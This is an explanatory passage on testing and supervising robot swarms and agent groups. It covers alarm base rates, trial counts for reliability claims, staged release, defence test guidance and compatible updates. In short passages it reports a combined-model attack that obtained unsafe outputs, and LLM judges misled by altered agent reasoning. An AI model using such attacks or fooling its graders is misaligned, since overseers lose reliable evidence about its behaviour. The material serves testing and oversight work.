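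*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests estimating whether a swarm still needs time from how long ago it received its last order, how accurately it follows its direction, and how well it holds together. A display could show accuracy and cohesion as gauges. The operator has a reason to wait while they are still improving, but if they stop improving short of the target, as in a permanent deadlock, waiting longer may achieve nothing. If someone is in danger, the operator should not wait for the swarm to settle.

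### Alarms that are usually false

Since nobody can watch a swarm closely for hours, operators depend on alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a fleet once a minute, and harmful group behaviour occurs in one minute out of 1,000. The monitor detects 95% of these events and raises a false alarm in 2% of normal minutes. Over 100,000 minutes, it detects 95 of the 100 real events and raises 1,998 false alarms in the other 99,900 minutes. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, about 4.5%, are real.

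The operator gets about 30 alarms a day, and only one or two are real. People who find that most alarms are false tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. If this operator ignores half the alarms at random, the share of real events that get a response falls from 95% to 47.5%.

Better detection would hardly help, because nearly all the alarms come from normal minutes:

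| Monitor | Alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Detects 95% of events, with false alarms in 2% of normal minutes | 30 | 4.5% |
| Detects every event, with the same rate of false alarms | 30 | 4.8% |
| Detects 95%, with false alarms in 0.2% of normal minutes | 4 | 32% |
| Two independent monitors like the first, both of which must agree | 2 | 69% |

The pair of monitors misses about 10% of events instead of 5%, and it achieves the 69% only if their errors are independent. If both react to gusts of wind, they will often be wrong at the same time.

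The operator can act as the second check, but Walker's results suggest that people watching motion will see some patterns that aren't there. If the operator confirms 90% of the real alarms from the first monitor and 30% of the false ones, only about one in eight confirmed alarms is real. Showing the operator the marker that triggered the alarm, next to its baseline, would provide a more reliable basis for judgment than the motion alone.

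Real events can also arrive in bursts, as they did in the San Francisco power cut. Software can spare the operator forty separate alerts about stationary cars by combining them into one that gives the number of cars, the district and the time the first car stopped.

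## How is a new capability demonstrated to operators?

An operator who recognises a group behaviour still has to decide whether to rely on it. Suppose the cloakroom's owners have adopted the queues described earlier, in which waiting robots line up along one side of a doorway and guests get through faster. The developers know what causes the queues, but the staff on duty have always cleared the doorway themselves. Before the staff stop clearing it, a demonstration has to show them that the robots can form a queue, how reliably they do so, and under what conditions they stop.

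### What a single good run proves

One successful run, or a pattern that appears once in a novelty search, shows only that the behaviour can occur. A swarm that forms a queue in only 5% of attempts could still do so in a single demonstration. After one success, operators can therefore rule out only a reliability below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The evidence is even weaker if the developers choose which run to show. If a behaviour works 10% of the time and they film 20 attempts, they have an 88% chance of filming at least one success, so viewers need to know how many attempts there were.

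To find out where the behaviour stops working, the developers have to vary the conditions until it fails. Suppose they run 20 trials at each of five levels of crowding:

| Robots arriving together | Orderly queues in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 19 |
| 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 3 |

The overall success rate is 74%, but it does not match any situation the staff will face. Queues nearly always form with up to six robots and rarely with ten. Staff who know this can get ready to help when they see eight robots approaching. If they know only the average, they will probably step in too often on quiet evenings and too rarely on busy ones. The developers could also raise the average by running more of the easy trials.

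The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), a policy on dependable AI, applies the same idea to machine learning. It says the data used to check a model should include cases inside, on and beyond the boundary of the model's operational design domain.

### How many successes are enough?

If a swarm succeeds with probability R in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. To support a claim of 95% reliability with 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a swarm with exactly 95% reliability would pass no more than 5% of the time. Since 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1% and 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%, the developers need 59 successes in a row.

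| Reliability to support | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The developers have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they restart the count after every failure, even a mediocre swarm will eventually succeed 59 times in a row. A swarm that succeeds in 93% of trials will do so after about 1,000 trials on average, and a simulator may run that many in an afternoon.

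If the robots form 60 queues an evening, 95% reliability means about three failures an evening, and 99% means about four a week. That may be acceptable at a doorway between two storerooms but not at a fire exit. JSP 936 requires developers to demonstrate performance targets with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure.

### How interaction undermines the count

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that their conditions come from real use and that the system stays the same. Interaction between components can undermine each of these assumptions.

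Queues that form on the same evening share the same crowd, floor and robots, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the swarm forms 59 good queues over three evenings. If the evening entirely determines the result, the developers have three independent trials, which support a reliability of only 37%. The reliability they can claim probably lies between 37% and 95%, depending on how much the queues have in common, but they can't work it out from the total of 59 alone.

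Testing robots separately doesn't show how reliably they will work as a group. After 299 successes, the developers can claim 99% reliability for one robot. If 50 of these robots fail independently, they all behave correctly only 61% of the time. In practice they may do better or worse, because robots with the same software tend to fail in the same situations, and a robot in a group receives inputs that it never receives alone.

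Trials can also be run under the wrong conditions. If only six of the 59 successes happened on crowded evenings, those six support a claim of only 61% reliability on such evenings. Guests can also change the conditions as they get used to the robots. Once they learn to walk past the queue on the free side, they may leave less room for robots coming the other way, and trials with first-time visitors would not have shown this.

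At ten trials a day, 299 trials take a month. If the developers update the software every two weeks, they can't complete the trials on any one version.

Some language-model agents keep a memory of earlier work, so they may change without an update. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions that language-model agents weaken, including that behaviour is repeatable and that evidence stays current. It suggests repeating each task with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory to measure how much the results vary by chance.

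This variation can be large enough to make a demonstration meaningless. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which the reported effects of seven were smaller than the normal variation between runs. If two identical groups each succeed 70% of the time and each makes 20 runs, their results will differ by ten percentage points or more over half the time.

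Someone also has to decide what counts as a success. An agent can reach an acceptable answer by using the wrong tool or doing something irreversible, so judging runs only by their final answers may overstate the success rate. Developers sometimes use another language model to grade the runs, but Richard and colleagues report that such judges are unreliable. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

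### From simulation to wider use

The staff should not have to choose between no robots and full reliance on them. The developers can release the queues in stages, each with its own evidence:

| Stage | What happens at the cloakroom | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Fifty simulated robots meet crowds of different sizes | Queues form reliably, and the developers know where they fail |
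| Silent running | The new software receives live data and records what it would do, while the old software steers | The recorded decisions make sense on real data |
| Limited release | The robots queue at one doorway on chosen evenings | Results agree with the simulation, and staff can switch back safely |
| Supervised use | The robots queue everywhere while trained staff watch the busy doorways | Few interventions, with the reason for each on record |
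| Wider use | Normal staffing, and later other venues | Safety performance indicators stay within their limits |

Silent running is useful for testing a single machine, but it is a weak test of emergent behaviour. The new software might select a move to the wall, but the robot doesn't move, so its neighbours and the guests have nothing to react to, and the interactions that form a queue never take place. This stage can reveal sensing errors and poor decisions by individual robots, but a good result is no evidence that the group will behave well.

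A limited release can fail in a similar way if it has too few robots. A blackout trial with 30 of the hypothetical taxis described earlier would have shown no backlog. It is therefore better to limit the place and the hours than the number of robots that meet. Putting ten robots at one doorway, for example, reveals more about crowding than spreading them across five.

Developers can also mix real and simulated machines. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in realistic conditions, calls for combining the live system with simulations to explore failures safely. Five real robots could react to 45 simulated ones, although the real guests could not react to the simulated robots.

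During supervised use, the staff's corrections can make the robots look better than they are. If the robots start 300 queues and the staff step in on 12 of them, every guest may get through, but the robots managed only 96% of the queues alone. The developers should count those 12 as failures unless a replay shows that the queue would have formed without the staff's help.

A falling number of interventions is also ambiguous. Richard and colleagues point out that operators approve more of a system's recommendations both when it becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. They advise recording when and why operators reject a recommendation. The developers could also occasionally put bad recommendations in the queue, in safe conditions, to check that operators still notice them.

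### What US and UK defence guidance adds

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is advisory, supports a staged approach called "task-based certification". Testers certify a system for limited operations with specific tasks, then add tasks as the evidence grows. For the cloakroom, the certificate might initially cover queues of up to six robots at the main doorway.

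It also recommends testing after a system enters service. Testers can plot failures, losses of control and wrong decisions over time to predict when the system will be good enough. But most models of these curves ignore changes in the surroundings, and simple models may not suit complex systems. A falling failure rate during a quiet winter would therefore be a poor basis for predicting how well the robots will work during a summer festival.

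The manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected range of performance, and whether users can recognise and respond to unexpected behaviour. Test teams must also document emergent behaviour, and each programme needs criteria for when to test again after the system enters service. Testers must support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode.

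However, the manual as issued in December 2024 does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, so it leaves out groups of language-model agents. This gap matters because the renamed US Department of War launched a network of AI agents in June 2026 to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders, as Richard and colleagues describe. The department promised rigorous testing. The guidebook does not cover decision aids that take no physical action either, although the department has a separate guidebook for AI-enabled systems.

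The British policy requires developers to consider emergent effects between systems and failures that spread from one to another. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must take it out of service until the appropriate authority has reviewed it. Users must also take part in testing software updates and retrained systems. The Ministry of Defence describes the policy as its principal framework for adopting AI safely. According to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, the second part, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public. Outsiders therefore can't check how assessors apply that part.

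### Which changes should reopen approval?

People often use groups of agents because the agents solve problems flexibly together, so Richard and colleagues do not treat emergence as a failure in itself. They think testers mainly have to show that wanted emergent behaviour is reliable and that unwanted emergent behaviour is unlikely. The trial numbers given above apply to both if the developers count each trial without the unwanted behaviour as a success.

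A change to the group can invalidate this evidence even if every member passes its own tests. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two language models each complied with less than 3% of unsafe requests when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe results 43% of the time. Two independent 3% chances of failure would have produced a figure of about 6%. The experiment tested a deliberate attack rather than a working team, but it shows that testing models separately can reveal little about how they behave together.

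For this reason, Richard and colleagues adopt a rule from Reid and colleagues' report for the Australian government. Under this rule, a change in the group's membership or structure reopens approval of the whole group. Adding 20 robots to the cloakroom would count as such a change, as would letting another manufacturer's robots use the same doorway.

But repeating every test after every small change would be very expensive. One alternative is a change control plan, in which the authority approves a limited range of modifications in advance, as US regulators do for medical devices. Another is a screening rule that determines which evidence remains valid after an update. For example, changing the colour of a robot's lamp might leave the queue trials valid, unless other robots use the lamp to recognise that robot.

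Neither method covers a system that changes unannounced. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system, including its starting memory, and regularly giving it a sample of the live system's inputs. If the two start to behave differently, the approval comes up for review. The copy has to stay frozen because updating it would hide slow drift. To detect emergent behaviour, the developers would have to copy the whole group and let its members interact, because a copy of one agent shows little about how the others affect it.

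Nobody has established how large a difference should reopen approval, and Richard and colleagues call this a primary unresolved issue. A low threshold could mean retesting the system every week, while a high one could leave a dangerous change in service. Richard and colleagues base their conclusions on the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, not on tests in operation, and many of the methods they discuss have not been validated in military use. Their most practical suggestion is to give evidence an expiry condition and make a named person or body responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For example, the cloakroom's approval might expire after six months, at the next software update or when the swarm grows beyond 50 robots, whichever comes first.

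### Choosing examples for people to watch

Operators can't watch hundreds of trials, so someone has to choose what they see. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a policy summary as a small set of situations, each with the actions the agent took, that together show how the agent generally behaves.

The best-known method is HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018. It looks for moments when the agent's choice makes a big difference. As *From Actions to Words* (2025) explains, the importance of a situation s is

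I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the future reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s. Suppose a robot at the doorway expects a reward of 8 if it waits and −2 if it drives on. The importance is 8 − (−2) = 10. On an open floor, turning left might be worth 5.0 and turning right 4.9, so the importance is only 0.1. HIGHLIGHTS keeps the most important situations it encounters and adds the moments around each one to make a short clip.

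All the clips might then show the same doorway, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. This leaves room for situations that are less important but different.

*I Don't Think So* (2021) reports that studies have found HIGHLIGHTS summaries help people understand what agents can do. But two agents that differ greatly in overall ability may behave alike at the most important moments, so their summaries can look the same. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Amir and Amir's Pac-Man clips represent the agent's best performance. Such summaries are good for showing what an agent can do but poor for showing how often it fails.

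The formula is also hard to apply to a swarm. If each of 50 robots can either wait or go, they have about 10¹⁵ possible combinations of actions at every moment. Many robots also follow fixed rules and do not calculate expected rewards. Developers could instead choose moments when a marker for the whole group, such as the share of robots standing still, changes quickly or comes close to its limit. Clips chosen this way would at least show interactions.

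### Failures, practice and reliance

The staff also need to see failures, especially ones that begin like successes. A clip of eight robots that start to line up and then block the doorway would teach them more about the capability's limits than another clip of a good queue. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that summaries of critical situations give a restricted view of an agent's abilities, but that some methods can find and display its weaknesses. In a study described in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, showing people critical situations led to an appropriate level of trust in the agent.

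Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on what people see. Richard and colleagues summarise research in which displays that made automation more transparent tended to improve people's awareness and their use of the system, though some of them also increased mental effort. Explanations sometimes made people rely on a system too much by making its output seem more plausible. More automation tends to improve routine performance but also to make people slower to notice failures and worse at recovering from them. A demonstration that shows only successes could therefore increase the staff's trust without improving their ability to spot a failure.

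A good test of understanding is whether staff can predict what the robots will do. The developers could stop each clip before the outcome and ask the staff whether they would step in. Someone who has learned nothing and always trusts the robots would score 95% if 95% of the clips ended well, but only 50% if half ended badly. The developers should also count the two kinds of error separately, because stepping in unnecessarily wastes a few seconds, while failing to step in could leave a guest trapped behind a blocked door.

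Operators also need practice, because watching clips doesn't teach them when and how to act. In the experiments on neglect benevolence described earlier, people learned to give a swarm orders at close to the best moment, a skill they can practise only if the swarm responds to them. JSP 936 calls for training in a wide variety of scenarios, including edge cases that put the people and machines under stress and force them back to older ways of working. At the cloakroom, the staff could practise with ten robots at one doorway, switching off the queues and clearing the robots by hand. The developers could then measure whether practice improves the staff's decisions in new situations.

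### When a better update makes the team worse

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied teams in which a person makes the final decision after reviewing an AI system's output. They argue that an update can make the system more accurate but the team less successful, because the system's behaviour no longer matches what the person has learned about it.

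Suppose the robots form 90 good queues out of 100. All ten failures happen when a guest has a pushchair, so the staff have learned to step in whenever they see one, and all 100 groups of guests get through without trouble. An update then raises the robots' success rate to 95%, but the five failures now happen when the floor is wet. The staff still help guests with pushchairs, who no longer need it, and don't expect trouble on a wet floor. The combined success rate of robots and staff therefore falls from 100% to 95%, even though the robots have improved.

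A compatible update avoids new errors in situations that the old version handled correctly. One measure of compatibility is the share of the old version's successes that the new version keeps, which here is 85 out of 90, or about 94%. An update that failed seven times, always with pushchairs, would be less accurate than this one, but its compatibility would be 100% and the team would still handle all 100 cases.

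Bansal and colleagues found in three high-stakes domains that standard machine-learning methods did not produce compatible updates. They propose adding a penalty for new errors during retraining. In simplified form, the developers choose the version with the lowest value of

all errors + λ × new errors,

where λ sets how much compatibility matters. The wet-floor update scores 5 + 5λ and the pushchair update scores 7, so the developers would choose the pushchair update if λ is above 0.4. This choice would be wrong if failures with pushchairs were much more dangerous, since the formula treats all errors as equally serious.

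People also learn different things from the same system. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user's experience. With the version chosen for each user, the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility improved by 12.7% on average, with a spread of 17 percentage points. Some other versions made the trade-off worse on average, so personalising an update doesn't automatically help. Personalisation is also difficult when several people supervise the same swarm, because an update that suits one shift may surprise another.

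When machines interact, an update to one also has to be compatible with the others. A robot with new software might make no new errors when tested alone but pause half a second longer at doorways, which could be enough to break up a queue of robots running the old version. Developers would have to count new errors in trials of the whole group, including trials that mix old and new software. If they can't remove the new failures, they can show them to the staff and let the staff practise responding to them before the update goes live.
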